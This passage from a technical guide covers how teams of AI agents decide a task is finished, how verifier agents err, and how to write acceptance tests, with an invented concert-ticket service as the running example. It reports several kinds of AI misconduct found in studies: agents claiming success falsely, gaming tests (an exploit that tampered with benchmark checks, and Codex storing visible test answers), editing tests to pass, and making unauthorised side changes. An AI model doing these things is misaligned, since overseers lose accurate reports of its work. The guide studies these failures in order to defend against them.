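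Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios and stopped each at fixed points to separate missing reports from wrong ones. Most models again reported much less reliably during the work than at the end, but when they failed here, they mostly omitted the report or called the next tool instead. Telling the model the correct stage did not generally solve the problem, and a reminder improved results by at most 9.3 points.

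In another test with eight models, a setup that relied on these tags completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than one that stopped when the model requested no tool. Of the runs with tags, 1.6% stopped because the model claimed too early that it had finished, while 22.7% stopped because the tag was missing. The two setups also gave the models different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

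### When one agent's "done" reaches another

Each agent in these experiments worked alone, so the results cannot show what a team does with a false claim. In a team, the claim becomes an input for the next agent, which may open the file and notice that it is incomplete, or may build on the file and make the fault harder to find.

The rates do not apply to teams either. The household agents received almost no feedback by design, and the robots made mistakes partly because positions are hard to judge from pictures. A coding agent can usually run its program and read the result. But a team can fail even when every claim is true at the time it is made. One agent may correctly report that its module works, and another may then break that module by changing a shared file.

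The closest evidence on teams comes from another scripted test by Wang and colleagues, who told models that a tool they needed was no longer available and that the unfinished step now belonged to another system. The user's task was no closer to finished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The increase combines the effects of losing the tool and handing over the step. The result suggests that models may use "completed" to mean that they have nothing left to do themselves.

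On τ²-bench, some models made the reverse mistake. Some of its tasks are complete once the agent has transferred the customer to a human, but GPT-6 Astra reported completion in none of 18 such cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8 of 20. A coordinator that receives "completed" therefore cannot tell whether it refers to the agent's own part or the whole task, or whether a handover counts as completion.

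### Keeping a list of unfinished features

Agents that work one after another face a related problem. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes projects too long for a single context, in which each new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones. Late in a project, a new agent would sometimes "see that progress had been made, and declare the job done". The agent apparently mistook a partly built application for a finished one because it had no record of what was still missing.

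Anthropic's remedy was to have an initial agent turn the request into a list of features before any coding began. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026), the list is a file with a flag for each feature that records whether it passes its tests. Later agents can look for unset flags instead of judging whether the application looks complete. According to JR Academy's guide to the method, agents may change only the flags and may not edit or remove features. They may set a flag only after trying the feature in a browser as a user would, because unit tests can pass while the interface is broken.

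The list makes it harder to overlook a feature, but the initial agent may leave out a requirement, and every later agent will then treat the shorter list as complete. The coding agents also set the flags themselves, so a flag is still a model's claim about its own work. Anthropic's team chose JSON for the file because its models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, but as AI Engineer notes, the format does not prevent overwriting. File permissions would protect the file better. In a later design, Anthropic added a separate evaluator agent alongside a planner and a generator.

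### A stopping procedure

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's progress reports against the state of the task wherever that state can be checked independently. For a team, this means agents may propose stopping but do not make the decision. The procedure below combines that principle with the feature list and a budget. The evidence for these parts comes from separate studies, mostly of single agents, so it does not show how well the parts work together.

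1. Before dividing the work, the coordinator turns the user's request into a list of end conditions and marks each one as unmet. The working agents can read the list but have no permission to change it.
2. The program that runs the agents sets a limit on steps, time and cost, and reserves part of the budget for a last check.
3. Each agent reports on its own part in fixed terms: still working, ready, blocked, or handed over to a named agent. None of these reports ends the run.
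4. Any agent may propose to stop. The program also makes a proposal when the task queue is empty and no agent is working, and at regular intervals in case the work is complete and nobody has noticed.
5. After a proposal, the program pauses all editing, and an outside check compares the final state with every end condition. The agents that did the work cannot alter the check or its verdict.
6. If every condition holds, the program reports the work as finished and allows no further changes.
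7. If any condition fails, the program sends the unmet conditions to the coordinator, and work resumes while the budget lasts.
8. If the budget runs out, the program uses the reserve for one last check. Unless every condition holds, it reports the work as unfinished and lists what is missing, whatever the agents' last messages claim.

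## What a verifier agent catches and what it misses

When the end conditions are precise, such as a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, an ordinary program can serve as the outside check. For looser conditions, developers often use a verifier agent, which is an agent that judges other agents' work. Verifier agents make mistakes too, and what they miss depends largely on the evidence they receive.

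### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier needs the user's original request, because the coordinator's plan may omit a requirement. It also needs evidence of what the agents did. The table shows what a verifier can learn about a flight booking from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Final report | Whether the agent claims to have booked the flight |
| Trace | Whether the agent sent a booking request, and what reply it got |
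| Artefact | Whether the saved itinerary has the right date and passenger |
| Running system | Whether the reservation exists in the airline's database |

Many verifiers return only a score or a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also returns its evidence. This verifier receives the task, the trace, the final answer and the finished files, sometimes with a snapshot of the files from before the run.

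One model turns the task into a list of acceptance conditions. It sees neither the working agent's trace nor the finished work, so that agent cannot narrow the goal to, say, passing the provided tests. A second model looks for flaws in the list by describing a wrong result that would satisfy it or a right result that would violate it. Other models propose a check for each condition, carry it out by inspecting files or running programs, and review the evidence. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly. A result supported only by the trace stays "unverified".

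The evidence lets a person see why the verifier accepted a result and repeat the checks. But models still interpret the task and choose the checks, so a requirement that the first model overlooks can go unchecked.

### The same work with more or less evidence

Sun and colleagues compared their verifier, which can inspect the final files, with one that reads only transcripts. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each verifier had to pick the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The choice mattered on 36 tasks, where some runs had passed and others had failed. The transcript reader picked a passing run on 24 of them, and the verifier with file access did so on 30.

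The comparison somewhat favors the second verifier because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the top-ranked runs had passed. This helps a method that produces ties, as theirs does by sorting runs into a few broad verdicts. The two verifiers also work differently, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference in results. A stronger transcript-based method, which used another model, reached about 28.

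*OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, found a gap of similar size. Human annotators judged 120 completed tasks. A program that read the exact state of the applications agreed with the annotators on 113 tasks, while a language model that used the trace and screenshots agreed on 95. Here too, the program and the language model differed in method as well as in the evidence they used.

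Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven models judge the same recorded runs twice, once with the full trace and once with part of it hidden. In one version they hid the work that an agent had delegated and showed only the returned result, which is often all that a coordinator sees. Of the judgments that were correct with the full trace, 30.9% changed to a wrong verdict or to no verdict.

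In a similar test that hid the steps inside larger operations, verifiers that answered immediately switched to a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and almost never abstained. Verifiers that had to cite evidence before answering switched to a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and abstained in 24.0%. The second result is better for an acceptance test, even though the combined rate of wrong verdicts and abstentions is higher, because an abstention can prompt someone to fetch the missing record.

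Restoring the hidden work recovered 86.9% of the judgments lost to delegation. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, asking them again without new evidence recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of lost judgments, while restoring the exact record recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. So some of the loss comes from the models' inconsistency, but most seems to come from the missing evidence. A team that wants reliable verdicts should keep its subagents' traces, even if the coordinator never reads them.

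When the trace and the final state disagree, a verifier should rely on the state. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a system that writes verifier programs, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. A verifier should consult the trace only for what the state cannot show, such as whether the agent asked the customer for confirmation before issuing a refund.

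Access to the running system helps only if the working agents cannot tamper with the check. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks. The official checks ran inside an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted whatever output came back.

### Agents that wrongly claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), the largest study of false successes, tested verifiers that could read only the record of a run. A false success is a claim of completion that the final state contradicts, such as a message confirming a refund that is not in the database. Advani collected 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, with agents from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark judges each run by comparing the final database with the correct outcome,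 and 1,730 runs failed.

Advani sorted the failed runs by their closing messages. A message with a phrase like "successfully" or "has been" counted as a false success, one with a phrase like "I cannot" as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
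| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures, not of all claims. There were 616 false successes in total. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of the claims were false.

A manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time. Some messages labelled as false successes may still have been true but incomplete. If an agent cancelled one order as requested but forgot a second, it could truthfully write that it had cancelled the first, and the phrase would still count as a false success.

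The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Advani found that this model tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, for instance by testing whether a phone works. This may discourage false claims, but telecom tasks also differ in that they involve troubleshooting devices, and the phrases used for labelling may fit those conversations less well because several concern refunds, bookings and orders. Advani treats the effect of the customer's access as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain with such access and had only 15 false successes.

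The second collection came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and used older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels did not depend on wording. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success. The two remaining designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of these claims (71%) were false, about ten times the share in the customer-service runs. These false successes made up 75.8% of the two designs' 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

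### How well judges detected false success

Advani measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose that a judge gives each run a suspicion score s. Take one false success F and one true success T at random. Then

AUROC = P(s_F > s_T) + ½ P(s_F = s_T),

the probability that the false success gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every false success scores above every true one.

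Five models judged a balanced sample of the customer-service runs under several sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when it did not see the agent's final message. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, did not improve the best result.

Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident closing language. Three judges that Advani examined in detail rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. But removing the closing message raised AUROC for only four of the five judges, and by at most 0.08, so the closing message cannot be the whole problem.

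Simple text classifiers, which learn the words and phrases associated with each outcome, did better. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the customer-service runs when tested on tasks absent from their training data. But they depend heavily on the domain. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but the judge's score is not evidence of poor judgment because this collection contains only failed runs. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given every run the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier learned to distinguish false claims of success from admitted failures, which is a different task from distinguishing good work from bad.

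Advani's claim that classifiers find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge also rests on an uneven comparison. When each flagged 10% of the customer-service runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes in the judge's sample by flagging 10% of the runs. The AUROC comparison is fairer because it does not depend on how common false successes are.

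In Advani's study, judges from 2024 and 2025 could barely tell true claims from false ones by reading a transcript. None of them inspected the final database, so the study provides little evidence about verifiers that can. Advani recommends checking the state directly where the stakes are high. A text classifier is more useful for deciding which runs to check first, since half the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

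### What an imperfect check is worth

A check with a known error rate can still be useful, and a short calculation shows how useful. Let p be the share of results that are right, t the share of right results that the check accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that it lets through. The share of accepted results that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 60% of a team's results are right, and its verifier agent accepts 90% of right results and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 results, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the results it accepts (54 of 66) are right. It also rejects 6 right results.

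On harder work, a result that passes the same check is much less likely to be right. If only 30% of all results are right, 56% of the accepted ones are. A developer who measured the check on easy tasks would therefore trust it too much on difficult ones.

A second check with the same error rates raises the share of accepted results that are right from 82% to 93% if its errors are independent of the first's. It accepts 90% of the 54 right results and 30% of the 12 wrong ones, leaving 48.6 and 3.6. The two checks together reject 11.4 of the 60 right results, up from 6 with the first check alone. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, the share stays at 82%.

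Rejecting good work matters most when there is no second attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed agents that fix real software bugs, with a language model as the verifier. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through the verifier lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Verifier programs written by Zhang and colleagues' system and by other systems also erred mainly by rejecting correct work. A verifier can achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything, so anyone who reports f should report t as well.

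### Why retrying does not remove the limit

A team whose work fails a check can try again until something passes. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the probability that the check accepts any one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of delivering a right result within N attempts is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first, the share of accepted results that are right, does not change. Iyengar calls this share the precision ceiling. The numbers above give the following outcomes.

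| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right result | Accepts a wrong result | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 5 | 81% | 18% | 0.5% |

Retrying delivers more right results but also more wrong ones, and the ratio between them stays the same. In this example, delivering results is worthwhile only if a wrong result does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

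Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes matters worse. Suppose the 60% average comes from two equally common kinds of task, with agents right 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other. On the first attempt, 82% of accepted results are right. But most tasks that need a second attempt are hard ones, so only 70% of the results accepted on that attempt are right. With unlimited attempts, the system delivers a right result on 76% of tasks rather than 82%.

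In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write up to 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original unit tests, an imperfect check, and used a much larger set of tests to find which of these were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the analysis, even if computation was free. For some models and levels of harm, it was best to make no attempts.

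Stroebl and colleagues also found that some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. In a later study of wrong programs alone, Iyengar found that the tests accepted a larger share of those written by stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but those look more like correct ones. A team that upgrades its working agents should therefore remeasure its check's false acceptance rate.

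These calculations assume that each attempt starts from scratch. An agent that learns why its work failed may fix the fault, which raises p. But it also learns what is being checked, and may pass the check without doing the task, as Codex did when it stored the answers to SpecBench's visible compiler tests. Feedback is safest when the final check includes something the agent has not seen.

### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

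Adding verifiers helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged the same answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The judges accepted 51% of wrong answers on average. If they had erred independently at that rate, at least six of the eight would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. In fact, this happened for a third of the wrong answers.

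Asking the judges again and taking a majority vote therefore gained almost nothing. With nine calls instead of one, each to a judge drawn at random from the eight, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and acceptance of right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system delivered up to 4.8 percentage points more right answers. Iyengar's rule is that extra votes reduce precision if they raise acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. A team can find out which case applies only by testing its judges on answers it has already marked.

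Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some of that agreement must come from wrong options that are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

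A judge may answer each question itself and accept any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half the questions that the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those, it will accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the agent's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones. The judges underestimated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

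*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached similar conclusions using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, judges favoured models similar to themselves, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a second opinion from another leading model will become less useful as models improve.

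Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so their figures may not carry over to finished software or reports. The studies do suggest using verifiers that draw on independent evidence, not just a different model. A judge that reads the transcript and a program that queries the database can fail for different reasons, because an agent's confident wording can sway the judge but has no effect on the query.

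### Should agents validate their own work?

There is a good case for letting the producing agent check its own work, because it knows which parts were difficult, already has the files open, and can fix faults immediately. *Aligning AI Teams* found that peer review did not reliably help, but appointing one of the coders as safety lead often did. Building part of a product therefore does not necessarily disqualify an agent from testing the whole.

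Self-checks can also be fairly accurate. In the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra's claims of success, treated as a check on its own work, had a false acceptance rate of 15%, half that of the check in the example above. The rate for Claude Opus 5, however, was 34%.

Sun and colleagues quote another favourable result, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose among five of its own runs per task and picked a passing one on about 78 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, using a related scoring method on the same runs, did so on 74. But bias does less harm in ranking than in a pass-or-fail check. A model that overrates all its own work by the same amount still ranks the best run first, but it accepts more wrong results.

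The main argument against self-validation is that a producer that misread the request will check its work against the same misreading. Similarly, a producer that assumes its booking went through has little reason to check the database. The producer may also be able to weaken the check by editing a test or dropping a condition it could not meet.

A fresh copy of the same model does not have the conversation in which the producer settled on its interpretation, so it may catch a slip that the producer no longer checks. But it has the same training, so it is likely to misread an ambiguous request in the same way and accept the same wrong answers. None of these studies compared a producer, a fresh copy and a different model as judges of the same finished work, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

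Using the same model as producer and verifier matters most when the verdict is the model's opinion. If the verifier has to judge whether a report is comprehensive, a copy of the producer adds little independent evidence. It makes little difference which model runs a database query that shows a reservation is missing. The producing agent should therefore test its work and fix the problems it finds, but it should not write the acceptance conditions or decide whether they are met.

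## How to derive an acceptance test from the overall objective

Somebody other than the producing agents has to write the acceptance conditions, working from the user's request. An invented example shows how. A concert hall asks a team of agents for a ticket service:

> Build a service that sells seats for our concerts. Customers pay by card. Until 24 hours before a concert, they can cancel and get their money back, minus a 10% fee. Email them about every booking and refund.

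The coordinator assigns booking, payment, refunds and notification to four agents. Every part passes its component checks, but the finished service has two faults.

Two agents' code can pass separate tests but fail when combined because the agents use different units. For a €40.00 ticket, the refund agent's code calculates a refund of 3600, in cents, and its test expects that number. The payment agent's code reads amounts in euros, and its test requests a refund of 36 and finds €36.00 on the card. When the two parts run together, the customer receives €3,600.00.

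The other fault appears when a customer cancels twice, perhaps by double-clicking. Each time, the booking code sets the booking to "cancelled" and requests a refund. Its test checks only the booking's status, which is correct either way. The refund code calculates the right amount for each request, and the payment code pays it. No agent had instructions to check for an earlier refund.

A test that catches both faults takes eight steps to design:

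1. Before dividing the work, turn the request into conditions that a test can check.
2. Trace each condition to the words in the request that it comes from.
3. Decide where in the final state or the running product to look for each condition.
4. Write scenarios that pass through several agents' parts.
5. List what must not change.
6. Add conditions on how the service reaches its result, where the user would care.
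7. Choose an oracle for each condition.
8. Keep some scenarios hidden from the agents.

### Conditions and the words behind them

| Words in the request | Condition | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "sells seats" | A paid seat has exactly one holder, and an unpaid seat has none | Seat records |
| "pay by card" | The customer pays the listed price once | Card provider's records |
| "cancel and get their money back, minus a 10% fee" | A cancellation in time frees the seat and returns 90% of the price, once | Seat records, card provider's records |
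| "Until 24 hours before a concert" | A later cancellation has no effect | Seat records, card provider's records |
| "Email them about every booking and refund" | The customer gets one email per booking and one per refund, stating the amount that moved | Customer's mailbox |

It matters that the conditions are written before the work is divided, because conditions written afterward tend to match the individual parts. For example, "once" in the third condition applies to booking, refunds and payment together, so it would be easy to leave out of all three briefs.

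Tracing shows which phrases have no condition, and so will go untested, and which conditions the test's author guessed because no phrase supports them. The fourth condition is partly a guess, since the request leaves out what happens to a late cancellation. The service could refuse it, or free the seat and keep the money. The author should ask the concert hall, which in this example prefers refusal.

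The links also help when the request changes. If the hall raises its fee to 15%, the third condition changes, and every scenario that expects a refund of €36.00 must expect €34.00 instead.

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of tracing for safety-critical systems. An engineer writes the requirements by hand and splits complex ones into single statements. Groups of agents then generate a series of formal models of the system, and one agent in each group records which requirement each element of a model came from. Each record includes the element's version and location, so a program can list everything that a changed requirement affects.

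The method is weakest at capturing what the requirements mean. Using several agents reliably improved the formal validity of the models, but it made them more accurate only with some language models, so a link can lead to an element that misstates its requirement. Wei and colleagues also use a program to check the generated behaviour for general properties, such as the absence of deadlocks, where parts of a system wait for one another forever. A ticket service that refunds €3,600.00 could still pass that check. Tracing shows that somebody has considered a requirement, but a test still has to establish that the product meets it.

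### A query that ran and looked plausible

A test of the whole product is of little use if it has nothing to compare the result with. The consultancy Thoughtworks gives an example from a health-insurance platform it worked on. A clinical reviewer asked an agent for readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure who belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. The reviewer found that the agent had included members of Original Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes, and started the period a year too early. The platform's end-to-end evaluation had missed all three mistakes because the query finished without an error and returned a believable-looking number.

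Thoughtworks concludes that developers should test every layer of such a system. It proposes "truth contracts", each of which states a requirement, how to measure it, how much deviation to tolerate, who owns it and what happens when it fails. Naming an owner makes sense here because the faults lay in two layers that belonged to different teams. Thoughtworks gives no figures on how well the contracts work. The end-to-end test in this case had no right answer to compare with, so the case is not evidence that end-to-end tests are too weak.

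The acceptance test could use made-up patient records. Suppose that 20 patients fit the request and 4 of them were readmitted, so the correct readmission rate is 20%. Five of the 20, including two of those readmitted, have only the newer diagnosis codes. The records also contain 10 Original Medicare patients, all readmitted, and 20 Medicare Advantage patients from 2023, none readmitted. Including the Original Medicare patients gives 47%, searching only for the old codes gives 13%, and starting a year early, in 2023, gives 10%. All three mistakes together give 27%, which looks plausible but fails the test.

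Where the test observes the result matters as much as the data. In the ticket service, the refund records contain 3600, which is correct in cents, and only the card provider's records show that €3,600.00 left the account. The test should therefore read those records and open the customer's mailbox instead of trusting a log entry that reads "email sent". Nobody can undo a payment or an email, as Khan points out, so the scenarios should run against the card provider's test system and test mailboxes.

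### The scenarios and their expected final states

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, provide a useful format for scenarios. Their benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Each task specifies a starting state, the user's goal, the available tools, the behaviour of a simulated user and a set of hidden checks. Every check c returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product,

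V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

so a single failed check fails the task. An average would be too lenient. A service that handled seats and emails perfectly but paid out €3,600.00 would score two out of three.

Every scenario for the ticket service begins with a fresh copy of the same state. It is noon on 1 June. A concert starts at 20:00 on 20 June and has two seats at €40.00 each. Ben has paid for seat 1, and seat 2 is free. Ana and Carl have test cards and no bookings.

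| Scenario | Seat 2 at the end | Money | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana books seat 2 | Ana's | Ana pays €40.00 | Ana: booking, €40.00 |
| 2. Ana books seat 2 and cancels on 10 June | Free | Ana pays €40.00 and gets €36.00 back | Ana: booking, €40.00; refund, €36.00 |
| 3. As 2, but Ana sends the cancellation twice | Free | As in 2 | As in 2 |
| 4. As 2, then Carl books seat 2 and Ana cancels again | Carl's | Ana as in 2; Carl pays €40.00 | Ana as in 2; Carl: booking, €40.00 |
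| 5. Ana books seat 2 and tries to cancel at 20:01 on 19 June | Ana's | Ana pays €40.00 | Ana: booking, €40.00 |
| 6. Ana tries to book seat 2, but the provider declines her card | Free | None | None |
| 7. Ana and Carl try to book seat 2 at the same moment | Ana's or Carl's | The holder pays €40.00, the other nothing | The holder: booking, €40.00 |
| 8. As 2, but the provider's reply confirming the refund gets lost | Free | As in 2 | As in 2 |

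The difference in units makes scenarios 2, 3, 4 and 8 fail. They fail even if the provider rejects any refund larger than the original payment, because Ana then receives nothing. The other four pass because they involve no refund. Once the agents fix the units, scenario 3 still reveals the double payment, since Ana gets €72.00 back for a €40.00 ticket. Scenario 4 reveals it too, and also tests whether Ana's second cancellation takes the seat away from Carl.

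Scenarios 7 and 8 depend on timing, so they need many runs. Repetition matters even more if the product contains a language model. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on an average attempt but completed only 47.5% of them in all twenty attempts.

### What must not change

A test can confirm every expected result and still miss damage elsewhere. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents that operate business software, acknowledges that its checks confirmed only that the requested state existed, so an agent that also created a second record still passed. Duplicates were rare, occurring on 2 of 200 tasks for one agent and none for the other. But a check of this kind would accept the service that paid a €36.00 refund twice, because it would confirm only that the refund existed.

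In every scenario, the ticket service must therefore leave the following conditions intact:

- Ben's seat, payment and mailbox stay as they were.
- Money moves only on the cards of customers who book or cancel in the scenario.
- Refunds for a booking never total more than 90% of what the customer paid for it.
- The price, the fee, the concert's time and the number of seats stay the same.
- No record of an earlier payment or refund changes or disappears.
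- Each email reaches only the customer it concerns.
- The service creates no bookings, payments, refunds or emails beyond the expected ones.

The last item covers changes the author did not foresee. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same idea in a benchmark of email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task specifies a goal and a list of changes the user has authorised. Any change the agent makes that is not on the list counts as collateral damage. A program identifies these changes from the recorded tool calls, without using the agent's own report.

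Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorised change. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The overall figure is higher because it includes ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should have asked a question first. Those tasks had no goal conditions, so no run could fail the goal. The method also needs adjusting to handle payments, because a set contains each element only once and two identical refunds would count as one authorised change. The ticket test therefore has to count changes as well as list their kinds.

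An overly strict list causes the opposite problem, because any working service writes logs and temporary files that nobody requested. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful side effects in coding, has a workable rule. It treats an outcome as unintended if the user did not request it, a careful agent could have avoided it, it violates normal expectations, and it comes from a misreading or from doing more than the task required. Making a script executable may be part of the job, but letting every user of the computer rewrite it usually is not. The rule can also cover what the agents do while building the service, such as deleting unrelated files.

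### How the service reached its result

Some violations can't be detected from the final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for them in airline and retail conversations from τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They counted a run as a success only if it passed the benchmark's own check and met six additional requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

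| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, with the six requirements | Airline, original | Airline, with the six requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes therefore involved at least one violation. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had checked the profile and left the database unchanged. In another, an agent booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

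The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, and scored best. Manual checks confirmed about nine in ten of the violations it reported, but did not measure how many it missed. The six requirements also give a loose description of company policy the same weight as an unauthorised refund, so some of these runs would be acceptable to an airline.

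For the ticket service, two conditions of this kind seem worth adding. The service must show the customer the total before it charges the card, and it must send the refund email only after the card provider has confirmed the refund. Otherwise a customer could receive an email about a refund that has not gone through. The second condition is easy to break, since Khan found that LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, can carry out the effects of tool calls in the wrong order. The test has to check both conditions against a time-stamped log. It should leave out conditions on steps the user has no reason to care about, such as which agent's code reads the seat records first, because those conditions would reject working services.

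### Choosing an oracle

**Exact state comparison.** The simplest oracle is a written copy of the expected final state, like the table of scenarios above. *τ-bench* (2024) relies on this method for most of its verdicts. Each task is written so that company policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database state. Preparing the tasks carefully takes a long time, but the comparison is then fast and replaces inconsistent human judgments.

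The comparison fails when the test's author has overlooked a legitimate outcome. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark would have counted any change to the database as a failure, so the agent passed only because the simulation ended early. The ticket test avoids one such mistake by accepting either Ana or Carl as the holder in scenario 7. It should also ignore details that may differ between correct services, such as booking numbers.

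If a trusted program already does the same job, a test can use it as a reference by running both programs and comparing the results. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives an example, in which Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents build the C compiler that SpecBench also tested. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He writes that the verifier must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

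The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate test failures to fix. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as the oracle. His test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it broke, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but still failed together, and finding them took a further search over combinations.

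Carlini reports that the resulting compiler could build a working Linux kernel, but it called GCC to compile the code for one phase of startup on x86 processors. Its own output for that phase was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. He had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but a test that checked only whether Linux started would have missed the call to GCC. When the product has access to a reference program, the test also needs to check that the product does not use it.

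The concert hall has no reference program, but a small one is easy to write. For each customer, it adds up the price of every booking and subtracts 90% of the price of each one cancelled in time. The result should match the card provider's records. The program's author must work from the request alone, because copying the refund agent's formula would also copy any mistakes in it.

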